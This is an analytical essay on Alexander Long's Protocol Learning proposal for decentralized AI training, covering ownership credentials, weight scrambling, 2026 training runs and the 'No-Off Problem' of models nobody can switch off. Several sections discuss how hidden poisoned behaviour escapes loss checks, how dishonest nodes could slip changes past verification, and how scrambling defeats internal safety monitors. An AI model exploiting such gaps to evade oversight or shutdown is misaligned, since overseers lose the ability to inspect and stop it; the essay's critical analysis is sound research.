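# Alexander Long's No-Off Problem: The Risks of AI Models Trained on Networks No One Controls

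## What Protocol Learning is and what Long's paper claims

Protocol Learning is a proposed way to train and run large AI models on computers that belong to many independent owners. No company coordinates the work, and each owner earns a share in the finished model. Alexander Long, founder of the start-up Pluralis Research, gave the approach its name. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he argues that it would lower the overall risk from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. He also concedes that it would create one serious new danger, which he calls the No-Off Problem, because no single person or organization could switch such a model off.

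The paper appeared at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Long posted the version readers now cite on the preprint server arXiv on 10 December 2024. It is a position paper in which Long surveys other people's technical results and argues for a view, without experiments of his own.

He also has a commercial interest in that view. Long finished a doctorate in deep learning at the University of New South Wales in 2021, then worked at Amazon as an applied scientist. He started Pluralis in December 2023 to build the kind of network that the paper describes. Weiss reported in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (2025) that the company's backers bought equity plus a right to any cryptocurrency that Pluralis later launches. Long and his investors stand to gain if people accept his argument, and much of the evidence on whether such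 networks can work comes from Pluralis itself, though none of this makes the argument wrong.

### The two existing routes

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has all of them can run and alter the model. Companies that offer frontier models to the public currently either keep the weights on their own servers and charge for access, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

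Long calls the second route "unsustainable" and predicts that it "will not continue". Training costs hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and a company that gives the result away has no obvious way to earn the money back. He grants that free weights make sense for a while, because a company that lags behind can use them to win over developers. His October 2024 essay, *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, adds that publishing weights exposes companies to more legal liability as they turn to private training data.

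The evidence since then is mixed. Meta, which used to publish the weights of its Llama models, switched to a closed model, Muse Spark, as the newsletter article *Life After Llama* describes. By August 2026 Meta had returned to open releases with a series named Glimmer, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). That counts against a flat prediction that free weights will end, but the details fit Long's argument better. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Long expects a company in that position to give weights away. Glimmer is also a smaller series, which Meta trained to learn from the larger, proprietary Muse Spark.

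Long's second complaint would stand even if the free releases never stopped. In *A Third Path* (2025), he points out that outsiders cannot see or change Llama's training data or help build the next version. Grants offer one way around this. About 1,000 researchers trained a model named BLOOM in 117 days with roughly €3 million of donated computing, then released everything. Long objects that grant-givers end up deciding what researchers build, and that each grant pays for a single training run.

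### How a model would be trained and sold

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often conflate distributed and decentralized training. In distributed training, one company coordinates several sites that may be far apart, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many parties contribute computers and no central body coordinates them. Protocol Learning is a form of decentralized training that also gives contributors part-ownership of the model and prevents any of them from obtaining all its weights.

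A run starts when someone proposes a model and persuades computer owners to join. Each computer is a node, and the nodes working at a given time make up the swarm. Long wants people to be able to join without anyone's permission. Pluralis's own system, Agora, is stricter in practice. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a central service, the Authorizer, which can check a computer's memory, connection and software before letting it join.

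The node then takes charge of one stage, a consecutive block of the model's layers. This division is possible because the layers of a neural network work in sequence. Stage *i*, with weights θᵢ, takes the numbers that the previous stage produced and passes on its own result:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁; θᵢ)

To do this, the node needs Xᵢ₋₁ and θᵢ, but never the weights of any other stage. In training, a batch of text passes forward through all the stages, and the last stage measures the error in the model's predictions. The correction then travels back along the same route so that each node can adjust its own stage. Each stage has copies on several nodes, so the run continues when one of them drops out. In Agora, these copies periodically average their weights to keep from drifting apart.

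Paying nodes gives them a reason to cheat, since a node could send back random numbers, which take almost no computation to produce, and claim the same reward as an honest one. The network therefore has to check the work, either by a proof or by spot checks backed by a deposit that cheaters lose.

Nodes whose work passes verification receive ownership credentials in proportion to the computing they contributed. The paper leaves the technical design of these credentials to later work, but the October essay gives an outline. People who join early take a bigger risk, because nobody yet knows whether the model will be any good, so Long suggests giving them a larger reward for the same amount of computing. One simple rule would tie the reward to the model's loss, a measure of its error, which starts high and falls steeply early in training. The designers would earn their stake by having the first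 part of the run to themselves, though they would also have to contribute some computing.

Once the model works, anyone who wants to query it needs a credential. Contributors can use their credentials or sell them. A buyer sends a query to the swarm, and the nodes pass it from stage to stage much as they did in training. Each credential works once. The network then absorbs the used credential and issues a new one to the trainers, who can sell it and so keep earning money from users.

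Long gives several reasons for rewarding contributors with ownership credentials instead of cash. Paying cash would require whoever started a run to have a large sum up front, which brings back the barrier he wants to remove. Small payments across borders are slow, and fees reduce their value. Contributors would also need access to the banking system, whereas ownership credentials require only a computer and an internet connection. His most important reason is that a contributor who earns a fixed rate per calculation has no stake in whether the model turns out well and may try to pass off bad work, while an owner earns more when more people use the model.

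Ownership also moves the financial risk onto contributors. They pay for hardware and electricity during training and get nothing back if the model fails. Long treats this as an advantage because it encourages people to commit computing power to models they expect others to want. But the risk may also deter the small participants he hopes to attract, since they can least afford to wait for a return or go without one.

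### Why nobody may hold a copy

The scheme fails if anyone can copy the model. Answering queries with a swarm that communicates over the internet is expensive, so someone with the full weights could load them onto servers in one building, answer the same queries for less and keep the proceeds. The credentials would lose their value, and because the owners of computers can foresee this, they would have no reason to join.

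Long therefore reserves the term Protocol Model for a model with two properties. Parties who do not trust one another can train it together, and nobody can ever extract the full weights. He calls the weights unextractable if assembling a usable copy would take any participant or group more computing than training the model from scratch.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, turn this into a number:

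excludability ratio = computing needed to produce an equally good copy ÷ computing needed to train the original

The numerator includes the copier's spending on taking part in the network and on any further training. When the ratio is very low, a small group can afford a copy and the network has nothing to sell. The 2024 definition requires a ratio above one. Splitting the model into stages does not guarantee that, because an attacker could keep rejoining under new names and collect the stages one by one. Long and colleagues therefore also scramble the weights over time so that the collected stages do not fit together.

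The code, training data and model design can all remain public under this arrangement. Long anticipates the objection that a model with hidden weights is not open source. He answers that you learn more about a model's behaviour from knowing how people built it than from having its weights.

### Five technical requirements

Before any question of payment arises, the training itself has to work. Long lists five properties that large-scale decentralized training needs:

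1. Low communication. Nodes can manage with ordinary internet connections.
2. Model sharding. The swarm can train models much larger than any single node could hold.
3. Free entry and exit. Any node can join or leave at will without disrupting the run.
4. Tolerance of malicious nodes. Training continues even when a fraction of the nodes actively try to sabotage it, which rules out a master node that everything depends on.
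5. Mixed hardware. Nodes can differ in computing power and in the speed of their connections.

In 2024 he found that existing systems showed many of these properties separately, but none combined all five. In one example from his survey, volunteers had trained a language model in 22 days on a changing collection of consumer machines, a job that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. But the model had only 72.5 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), every node held a full copy, and the organisers admitted only approved participants. Another group had split a model of one billion parameters into stages and lost only about 20 percent of the speed of centralized training, but assumed that every node was honest. Methods that tolerated dishonest nodes, up to about 9 percent of the total in one case, did not extend to models split across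 machines.

The properties also make one another harder to achieve. Catching saboteurs is harder when participants come and go, and dividing a model evenly is harder when the machines are unequal. Long nonetheless judged that the remaining obstacles were engineering problems, not theoretical ones.

Epoch AI, a research group outside the company, says in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that decentralized training is strictly harder than centralized training, and that slow connections are the main obstacle. Long takes 100 megabytes a second as the standard internet speed, but Epoch AI puts typical consumer uploads at around 60 megabits a second, less than a tenth of that. With the simplest method, training a model of 671 billion parameters over such connections would take 5,000 years, so training at this scale depends on reducing how much data the nodes send each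 other.

Nobody has yet built the network whose risks Long set out to assess, though Pluralis has made progress towards it since 2024. In its 2026 run, 330 contributed nodes of varying quality trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in stages over the internet, joining and leaving over 40 days. The run had four of the five properties on Long's list, though the model was far smaller than frontier models. It lacked the fourth, defence against hostile participants, which the system's online documentation, Pluralis Research's *Agora*, lists as future work, "not yet implemented". Avraham and colleagues also state that the run "was not decentralized", since it required particular nodes that Pluralis operated.

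### How strong the conclusion is

Long gives three main reasons why Protocol Learning could lower risk. Pooled computing could exceed what any one company owns, which would reduce the control a few firms and states have over the technology. Public training would let people inspect how a model was made. And because nobody could extract the weights, anyone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards would need the agreement of other participants. But he regards the No-Off Problem as the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

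Long is more confident in the abstract than in the closing section that Protocol Learning reduces risk. In the abstract he writes that its transparency, shared governance and wider access "ultimately reduce these risks compared to today's centralized regimes". In the closing section he writes that it "could reduce several key risk factors", and names concentration of power, access and transparency. The stronger claim dates back to the abstract of an earlier version, *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, where he called the approach Decentralized Learning and argued that it "reduces rather than increases" frontier risk.

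The closing section's claim that several risk factors would shrink does not imply the abstract's stronger claim that total risk would fall, because the No-Off Problem could add more risk than the other changes remove. To support the stronger claim, Long would have to weigh the No-Off Problem against the benefits, which he does not do, even roughly. His arguments support the closing section's claim better than the abstract's.

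### The case for keeping models stoppable

Other researchers worry that powerful AI may one day have to be stopped. Barnett and Scher wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development. They want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI on demand, before anyone decides to use it. Plans of this kind rely on compute governance, the regulation of AI through its chips and data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several such plans and finds that all of them require substantial control over computing. A swarm of privately owned machines would weaken that control because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it, a regulator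 would have "no single point of control" to target. Kryś and colleagues, who cite Long on the missing off-switch, compare decentralized networks with published weights. Anyone can download the weights, but running a model at scale still takes specialised computing that is mostly in large data centres, where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might offer no such place. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralizing AI would be good or bad overall, and suggest that governments may not need to act at all if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse keep up.

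## Would pooled computing weaken the largest AI companies and states?

Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few corporations and states can do it, and Long expects the industry to settle into an oligopoly. He most wants Protocol Learning to reduce the risk posed by the power this gives them.

### The case for spreading ownership

Long's most concrete example in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* is the AI tutor. A student might ask a model to explain integration by parts, which is settled mathematics, but might also ask how oligopolies form and whether they are bad, and that answer will shape how the student sees the world. People used to form such views from competing teachers, books and opinions. If most tutors run on a few models, a few companies will strongly influence what students believe, and outsiders will not know how those companies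 built the models.

Long also blames rivalry for careless development, arguing that companies that fear being overtaken make short-term decisions that compromise safety. He thinks shared training would remove this pressure if the contributors' combined computing exceeded any single company's. The best models would then come from cooperation, and a company that carried on alone would fall behind. He concedes that participants with more computing would still have more influence, but he expects smaller ones to keep a meaningful role.

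Long applies similar reasoning to countries. Smaller developed nations increasingly cannot afford to train frontier models, so they use models that companies elsewhere design and foreign governments regulate. Under the current system, they can get their own only if training becomes cheaper and extra scale stops improving models. In a network, a government or its citizens could contribute their computers and receive part-ownership and a say in the design. He adds that guaranteed access to strong models would ease some of the military competition between states.

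These arguments require different amounts of computing. The racing argument requires the network to beat the companies, since a company that is ahead has little reason to cooperate. A small country might be content to own part of a somewhat weaker model. The racing argument is also in tension with the one about the AI tutor. If cooperation produced one model better than all its rivals, most students would probably learn from that single source, which is what worries Long, though its design would be public and it would have more owners.

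### Bitcoin in watts and in dollars

Long does not expect volunteers to supply enough computing. The largest volunteer project, Folding@home, simulates proteins on donated computers. It peaked in March 2020 at 1.2 exaFLOPS, or 1.2 billion billion calculations a second, on more than two million devices. Meta planned to buy 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, which together would have a theoretical peak of about 350 exaFLOPS.

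Payment, he argues, changes the picture. The Bitcoin network rewards people called miners for running computers that secure it, and in 2022 they used an estimated 150 terawatt-hours of electricity. Mining involves a different kind of calculation from AI, so Long compares power consumption instead:

150 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 17.1 GW

17.1 GW ÷ 0.24 GW for Meta's 350,000 chips ≈ 71

The estimate for Bitcoin could be off by 50 terawatt-hours in either direction, so the ratio could be between 48 and 95. Long concludes that incentives can produce a pool two orders of magnitude larger than the largest centrally controlled ones.

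Long's arithmetic is correct, but it compares a worldwide industry with one company's chips, and it counts a watt of mining equipment as equal to a watt of AI equipment. Epoch AI values all of Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI site. That valuation relies on figures from the mining company IREN, whose costs are about $2 million per megawatt. An AI site at $30 billion per gigawatt costs $30 million per megawatt, or 15 times as much. This difference in cost explains most of the gap between Long's ratio of 71 and a ratio in dollars of about one. Most of the rest arises because AI sites have grown from the 0.24 gigawatts in Long's calculation to about one gigawatt.

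Dollars are the better guide here, because a network has to persuade people to buy or lend AI chips, and Bitcoin mining machines cannot train AI models. Bitcoin shows that a network without a central owner can attract some $30 billion of equipment. Filling 17 gigawatts with AI hardware would take about $500 billion, and Bitcoin does not show that incentives can raise that much. But Epoch AI estimates that a $30 billion site could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier run at the end of 2025. Long's comparison therefore supports the idea that a network could match a leading company if it pays as well as Bitcoin does, but not that it could be many times larger.

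### The gap at the end of 2025

Actual decentralized runs were nowhere near that size. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest of them at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than it estimated for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But they were growing quickly. Their computing had increased about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about 5-fold a year for frontier training, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year:

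years to catch up = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which implies a starting gap closer to 2,000. Either way, the two lines meet around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last that long, mainly because it is unclear where the computers would come from. The largest active network it found, Templar, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, roughly 1/300 of the rate of a leading data centre. A network that matched Folding@home's peak, which Epoch AI puts at twice Long's figure, could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation but not one at the 2025 frontier. Using Folding@home as the low case and Bitcoin as the high case, Epoch AI estimates that networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. That would sustain the current pace for three to six years, but networks would need growth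 close to the high case to catch up.

The best evidence for Long's argument is the amount of hardware that exists. Epoch AI counted AI chips worldwide equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres, such as Anthropic's New Carlisle site, each held the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Many of the other chips may sit idle for long periods. But the total includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, and Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to reach only a fraction of it.

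Adding participants also makes training less efficient. In one widely used method, each node trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies synchronize. Going from one node to eight reduces the model's quality as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times the computing of a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

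### What the 2026 runs achieved

Pluralis-8B, the 40-day training run that Avraham and colleagues describe, comes closest to Long's design. The run used 3.08 × 10²² operations to process 500 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model learns from.

Ordinary internet connections would normally make such a run impractical. One uncompressed transfer between stages is 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Avraham and colleagues restricted the model's internal signals to a small set of directions, so that nodes could send about a hundredth of the data and the receiver could reconstruct the rest exactly. Every 20 steps, the copies of each stage averaged only 5 percent of their weights while training continued. For each unit of rated computing power, the swarm processed about 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar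 model.

Slow connections should matter less as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation within them, so nodes spend more of their time computing. This supports Long's view that bandwidth is an engineering problem.

The number of participants is harder to increase, because every extra copy of a stage can drift from the others. Avraham and colleagues chose not to add machines to their slowest stage for this reason. They also admitted only about 60 contributors at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join, 404 never got in, so there was no shortage of willing people, at least for a run this small. The whole swarm, including Pluralis's own machines, had a rated speed of about 40,000 teraFLOPS, roughly that of 40 H100s.

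Pluralis followed this in September 2026 with Pluralis-13B, which its *What is Agora?* lists as a systems test. The run covered 62.4 billion tokens and used about a sixth of the earlier run's computing. Nodes now sent their results directly to one another instead of through coordinating computers, but record-keeping became more centralized. In Pluralis-8B, the machines stored the run's coordination records among themselves, whereas Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes "a central service" that keeps the swarm in agreement. Such a service is hard to reconcile with Long's rule against a master node.

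The run with the most computing took a different approach. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 participants contributing at a time. Each participant held the entire model, so each needed at least eight of Nvidia's powerful B200 chips. Participants alternated between training separately for 20 minutes and exchanging compressed updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. This figure is not comparable with Pluralis's 63 percent because it leaves out how efficiently the chips worked while they were running. Anyone with the hardware could join, and a validator checked samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model. The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released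 in 2023.

Renting enough chips to take part cost about $50 an hour, and Cruz objects in *Orion-100B* that "almost no one can join" on those terms. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead split a model of 100 billion parameters into 16 stages, with three copies of each, on 48 identical A100 chips in five American data centres. The model trained at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one building. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At 9,000 tokens a second, the run would have needed nearly four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. Cruz leaves mixed hardware and open participation to later runs.

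Cruz also makes an economic case, since the 16 A100 chips that hold one copy of Orion rent for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for Covenant's eight B200s. The lower rent makes it less expensive to take part, but it doesn't make training cheaper. By Nvidia's rated speeds, the eight B200s do more than three times as much arithmetic as the 16 A100s, so each calculation costs less on the B200s.

The table compares the four runs. Pluralis measured the computing used for its 8B model. The other figures are estimates based on the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

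| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Efficiency | Which of Long's five properties it showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 63% of a data centre's tokens per unit of computing | All except tolerance of malicious nodes |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Not stated | The same four, by design |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Chips computing 94.5% of the time | Low communication, free entry and exit; some defence against malicious nodes |
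| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 65% of data-centre speed | Model sharding; low communication, over fast connections |

None of these runs exceeds the range that Epoch AI gave in December 2025. If the record had kept growing 20-fold a year, it would stand at about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, about 25 times the computing used for Covenant-72B. One large run could still restore the trend, because progress comes in jumps. Pluralis's previous public run, in September 2025, used more than 1,700 consumer chips, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Eight months later, Pluralis-8B used about 19 times as much computing as that run.

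Clark (2026) notes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B was trained on about 160 chips, while a modern frontier model uses tens to hundreds of thousands. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that a successful network would challenge, but accepts that distributed training could move control of AI from a few companies to a "larger federated collective", though it would have to catch up first. Clark can also imagine many of the models on people's own devices coming from distributed training while proprietary models dominate in the cloud.

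### Who would own a successful network

If a network did reach the frontier, Long's rule that ownership follows computing would give the largest share to whoever brought the most chips. In an early snapshot of the Pluralis-8B run, from May 2026, Pluralis was supplying 92 percent of the computing. Under that rule, it would have earned nearly all of the ownership being handed out at the time.

The largest companies could do the same on a much greater scale. Long points out that owners of big clusters can join a decentralized run and earn a share, while scattered computers cannot contribute to a company's private model. He presents this as an advantage for the network, and it would bring in computing. But Epoch AI estimates that a leading data centre of late 2025 could perform 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. At that rate, it could match the operations of the whole Pluralis-8B run in under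 two minutes and those of Covenant-72B in less than half an hour.

The network could reach frontier scale much more easily with the big clusters, but their owners would then hold most of the model. A cap on each participant's share might help, but a company could get around it by joining under many names, which is hard to prevent in a network that anyone may enter without permission. It could also buy credentials from smaller contributors.

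Part-ownership could still spread power more widely than the current system does. In *A Third Path*, Long hopes that someone with only "a credible, good idea" could attract enough computing to train a frontier model and share in the proceeds. People who cannot afford the chips today could then develop such models, even if large companies owned much of each one.

The argument about racing is weaker. A company could contribute some of its chips to the network and still race by training a private model on the rest. Networks would also compete with one another for contributors, as Pluralis, Covenant AI and Macrocosmos are beginning to do. Long expects market forces to push contributors towards the "highest utility models for the lowest cost". Safety testing adds cost and delay, so owners who want a return have much the same reason to skimp on it as a company does.

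The technical advances would also benefit the largest AI companies. Google DeepMind and Meta have published significant research on decentralized training, which Epoch AI attributes partly to an interest in reusing older hardware and coping with failures. Microsoft, Google and others are building linked gigawatt-scale data centres, and could divide a ten-gigawatt training run among ten of them. Methods for training a model on home computers with slow connections can also be used across these sites, which have fast ones, so the networks would have to match larger training runs.

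Long's argument about small countries is stronger, because a country can benefit from part-ownership even if the network overtakes no one. It would still need suitable chips and a good location. Pluralis-8B accepted only computers with a round-trip network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre can travel about 8,000 kilometres and back in that time, so anyone further away could not join, whatever their equipment. Among the contributors Avraham and colleagues admitted, those with the longest delays completed about 40 percent less work than those with the shortest, partly because they tended to have slower hardware. Under Long's rule, they would have earned a correspondingly smaller share of the model.

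How far the network is behind the frontier also affects what such a country would own. Epoch AI expects more efficient training and better hardware to keep decentralized models from trailing by very much. Judging by Covenant-72B, decentralized models in early 2026 were roughly level with the open models of 2023.

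## Would public training and unextractable weights reduce misuse?

Long's arguments about misuse would apply to a network of any size, unlike his arguments about power, which depend on how large a network can grow. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, he argues that publishing a model's data, code and design would protect users from dangerous behaviour hidden in the model. He also argues that unextractable weights would stop people from privately removing the model's safeguards.

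Long's first argument concerns the secrecy of today's companies. Users can check whether a model is useful, but they don't know how it was made and can't be sure how it will behave in every situation. Long expects most people to choose the most accurate and useful model even if it is dangerous in some narrow area. Researchers call it poisoning when someone plants such behaviour deliberately, but it may also emerge unnoticed in training. If a network trained the model, everyone would know its design, data, algorithms and any later alterations, which Long says would remove "this entire risk category".

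The second argument is that nobody could privately retrain a Protocol Model to comply with harmful requests. When a model's weights are released, anyone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing such requests, then pass the altered version on. Changes to a Protocol Model would have to go through the network's governance, and many participants would have to agree to them.

Public training with unextractable weights would be a clear improvement on released weights. The gain over a model that a company keeps on its own servers is smaller, since customers can't alter those weights either. The main difference is that a company has a complete copy that someone could steal or leak.

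### What a public recipe can reveal

Pluralis-8B's training recipe is public, but its training data is too large for one person to read. The model learned from 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational text filtered from 96 snapshots of the web. At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, reading it all would take about 2,900 years without a break. Software can search the text much faster, but someone has to know what to search for. Much of the text comes from web pages that anyone could have written, so knowing where the data came from does not rule out planted text.

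Public data is more useful once someone has found a problem with a model, because researchers can look for the passages that caused it and the designers of the next model can leave them out. Outsiders can't search a secret dataset.

A recipe predicts a model's average performance. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model in a data centre on the same data as Pluralis-8B, with the same design changes, and its loss stayed close to Pluralis-8B's over the run's 27,000 steps. But loss is an average over all the text, so a model that turned dangerous only in response to one rare phrase would have almost the same loss as a safe model. Long's first argument is about this sort of narrow, hidden behaviour.

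A saboteur could also alter the model without changing the public data. Each node calculates its own corrections to the weights, and a dishonest node could send corrections unrelated to the data. Long's claim that people would know of any alteration therefore depends on work verification. A checker can repeat a node's calculation, but Long notes that rounding makes the same layer give slightly different results on the same data. The checker has to accept small differences, and a participant might hide small deliberate changes among them.

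For now, Agora relies mainly on the Authorizer's check that joining computers run unmodified software. Pluralis Research's *Overview* still lists defences against hostile participants as future work. Until Agora has them, the published recipe may not match what participants did.

### How the network would scramble the weights

At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Long and colleagues presented Unextractable Protocol Models, a method meant to stop people from collecting a model stage by stage. Neighbouring stages keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out, so the model behaves as before but pieces collected at different times do not fit together.

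For example, a model might have two stages with one weight each. The first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 2, so the whole model multiplies by 6. The stages then share a random number. The first multiplies its weight by that number, and the second divides its weight by it.

| | First weight | Second weight | Whole model multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 6 |
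| After a change by 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| After a further change by 5 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| First weight copied before the last change, second copied after it | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Real weights form matrices, which are grids of numbers. If V is the last matrix in one stage and U is the first in the next, the two nodes use a random matrix T and its inverse:

V U = (V T)(T⁻¹ U)

One node generates T and T⁻¹ and sends them to its neighbour. Each node multiplies its own weights by the relevant matrix, then deletes both matrices. To join an old piece to a newer one, a copier would need the product of all the transforms applied in between. In the example, the missing number is 5, which a copier could find by trial and error, but in a model such as Llama 3.2 1B, each transform is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, or about 4.2 million numbers.

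A dishonest node might keep a transform instead of deleting it and use it to connect pieces that are one change apart, so the network makes newcomers wait for two changes before joining. Transformers, the design behind most language models, make copying even harder. Part of the signal skips each layer and rejoins the output, which links the scrambling at the two ends of a stage. Someone copying the model would need versions of every stage from within three consecutive time steps.

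### What the tests found

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to two small public models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With the less precise numbers that developers often use to save memory, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. Applying the transforms to a precise copy of the weights kept on disk solved the problem.

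The scrambling added little overhead. A transform every 30 seconds added 3 percent to response time, 0.1 percent to the data sent and 10 percent to the memory used on the chip. During training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6 percent to training time. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, finished within 0.01 of the loss they reached without scrambling.

The bandwidth figure may be too low for a network like Agora. It is relative to uncompressed traffic between stages, but Pluralis-8B compressed that traffic about 100-fold. The same transforms would add about 10 percent to the compressed traffic, unless the designers could shrink them too.

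To test the protection, Long and colleagues joined mismatched pieces of Llama 3.2 1B. Perplexity rose above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model. Repairing the mismatched model with further training until perplexity fell to 20 took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch.

That result doesn't meet Long's 2024 definition, which required a copy to cost more than the original training. Long and colleagues now suggest that even a ratio above 0.1 would probably make a copy unaffordable, because a tenth of the cost of a very large model is still an enormous sum. This argument is convincing for small groups, but less so for governments and big companies. If a model cost $1 billion to train, a copy would cost $600 million at a ratio of 0.6 and $100 million at a ratio of 0.1.

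The ratio for a real network could also be lower than 0.6. The test scrambled the boundary between every pair of layers, whereas each stage of Pluralis-8B contains four to six layers that would still fit together. Fewer mismatched boundaries might take less training to repair. The test used a fixed target, a perplexity of 20, so it does not show how much training it would take to recover everything the original model could do.

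All of these experiments were simulations on single machines, without real network conditions or attacks that exploit clues such as timing. The method also covers only copying by people who take part in the network. It does not stop an ordinary user from copying a model by imitating its answers, as researchers did with translation models in earlier work that Long and colleagues cite.

Long's two arguments also conflict, because publishing the data and code lets anyone with enough computing power train a similar model without the safeguards. More people will be able to afford that as chips get cheaper.

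### How much honesty the scheme needs

Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest. They estimate a copier's chance of collecting a matching set of stages as:

chance ≈ (T − 2) × (3pR)ˢ

Here p is the copier's share of the nodes, R is the number of copies of each stage, S is the number of stages and T is the number of time steps. Suppose a model has ten stages with ten copies of each, and the network scrambles the weights every 30 seconds for 40 days. Someone with 0.1 percent of the nodes would have about a 7 in 100 billion chance of copying the model. Without scrambling, they would be almost certain to succeed.

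The protection weakens quickly as the copier's share grows. According to the exact version of the formula, a group with 2 percent of the nodes would almost certainly succeed. This calculation assumes that the network reassigns nodes at random at every time step. Long and colleagues recommend keeping each node in the same stage, which would make copying harder.

Scrambling offers no protection against someone who holds every stage at once, because pieces from the same moment always fit together. Long and colleagues assume that no participant has enough computing power to do that. But Long also hopes that the owners of large clusters will join, and a network would probably need them to reach the frontier. A company that could supply much of a frontier network's computing power might also be able to take a place in every stage and assemble the model.

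### What protected the weights in Pluralis's runs

Pluralis was itself in that position, because it had every part of Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues write of Agora that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the outside contributors, who could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, and it kept four nodes in each of the others. It also saved checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, to cloud storage every 500 steps.

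The Pluralis-8B run does not appear to have used scrambling. Avraham and colleagues mention Unextractable Protocol Models as an extension of their approach, but describe no transforms in the run. They also trained the model with AdamW, whereas the scrambling experiments used Muon, a different method of updating the weights that is compatible with the transforms. Pluralis's list of the research behind Agora, which covers runs up to September 2026, does not include the scrambling paper.

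Pluralis published Agora's code, but Avraham and colleagues don't announce a release of Pluralis-8B's weights. In this respect, the model is closer to a company's private model with public code than to Long's idea of a Protocol Model.

Protecting the weights may be harder in post-training, when developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes an experiment in which 14 Macs generated answers that a central trainer used to update the model. Each Mac needed the newest weights to do this. That setup would not work for a Protocol Model, which would have to go through post-training without giving anyone a full copy of its weights.

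### Inspecting a model that nobody holds

Secrecy also creates a safety problem, which Long and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement. They write that their method prevents safety evaluations and content controls because people can't inspect or disable a model's weights. They add that it could help people host harmful AI services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis".

This is hard to reconcile with Long's claim in *A Third Path* that the approach offers "far stronger auditability" than releasing the final weights. He calls the inability to see the full weights a "single compromise" that preserves every benefit of open source. The auditability claim makes sense for the training process, since a company can release weights while hiding the training data. But an auditor also needs to examine the finished model, especially if studying the training process can't reveal hidden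 behaviour.

The impact statement goes slightly too far in the other direction. Anyone with access credentials could still ask a Protocol Model questions and study its answers, but outsiders would lose the methods that need the weights. When a model's weights are released, researchers can examine its internal workings or retrain it to find out whether it has dangerous abilities it does not normally show.

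Scrambling would also make it harder to monitor the model's internals. Some safety tools check the numbers that pass between layers for warning signs. Each transform changes what those numbers mean, so a detector built before a transform would stop working after it. An honest node could adjust its own detector before deleting the transform, but a researcher outside the swarm could not adjust theirs.

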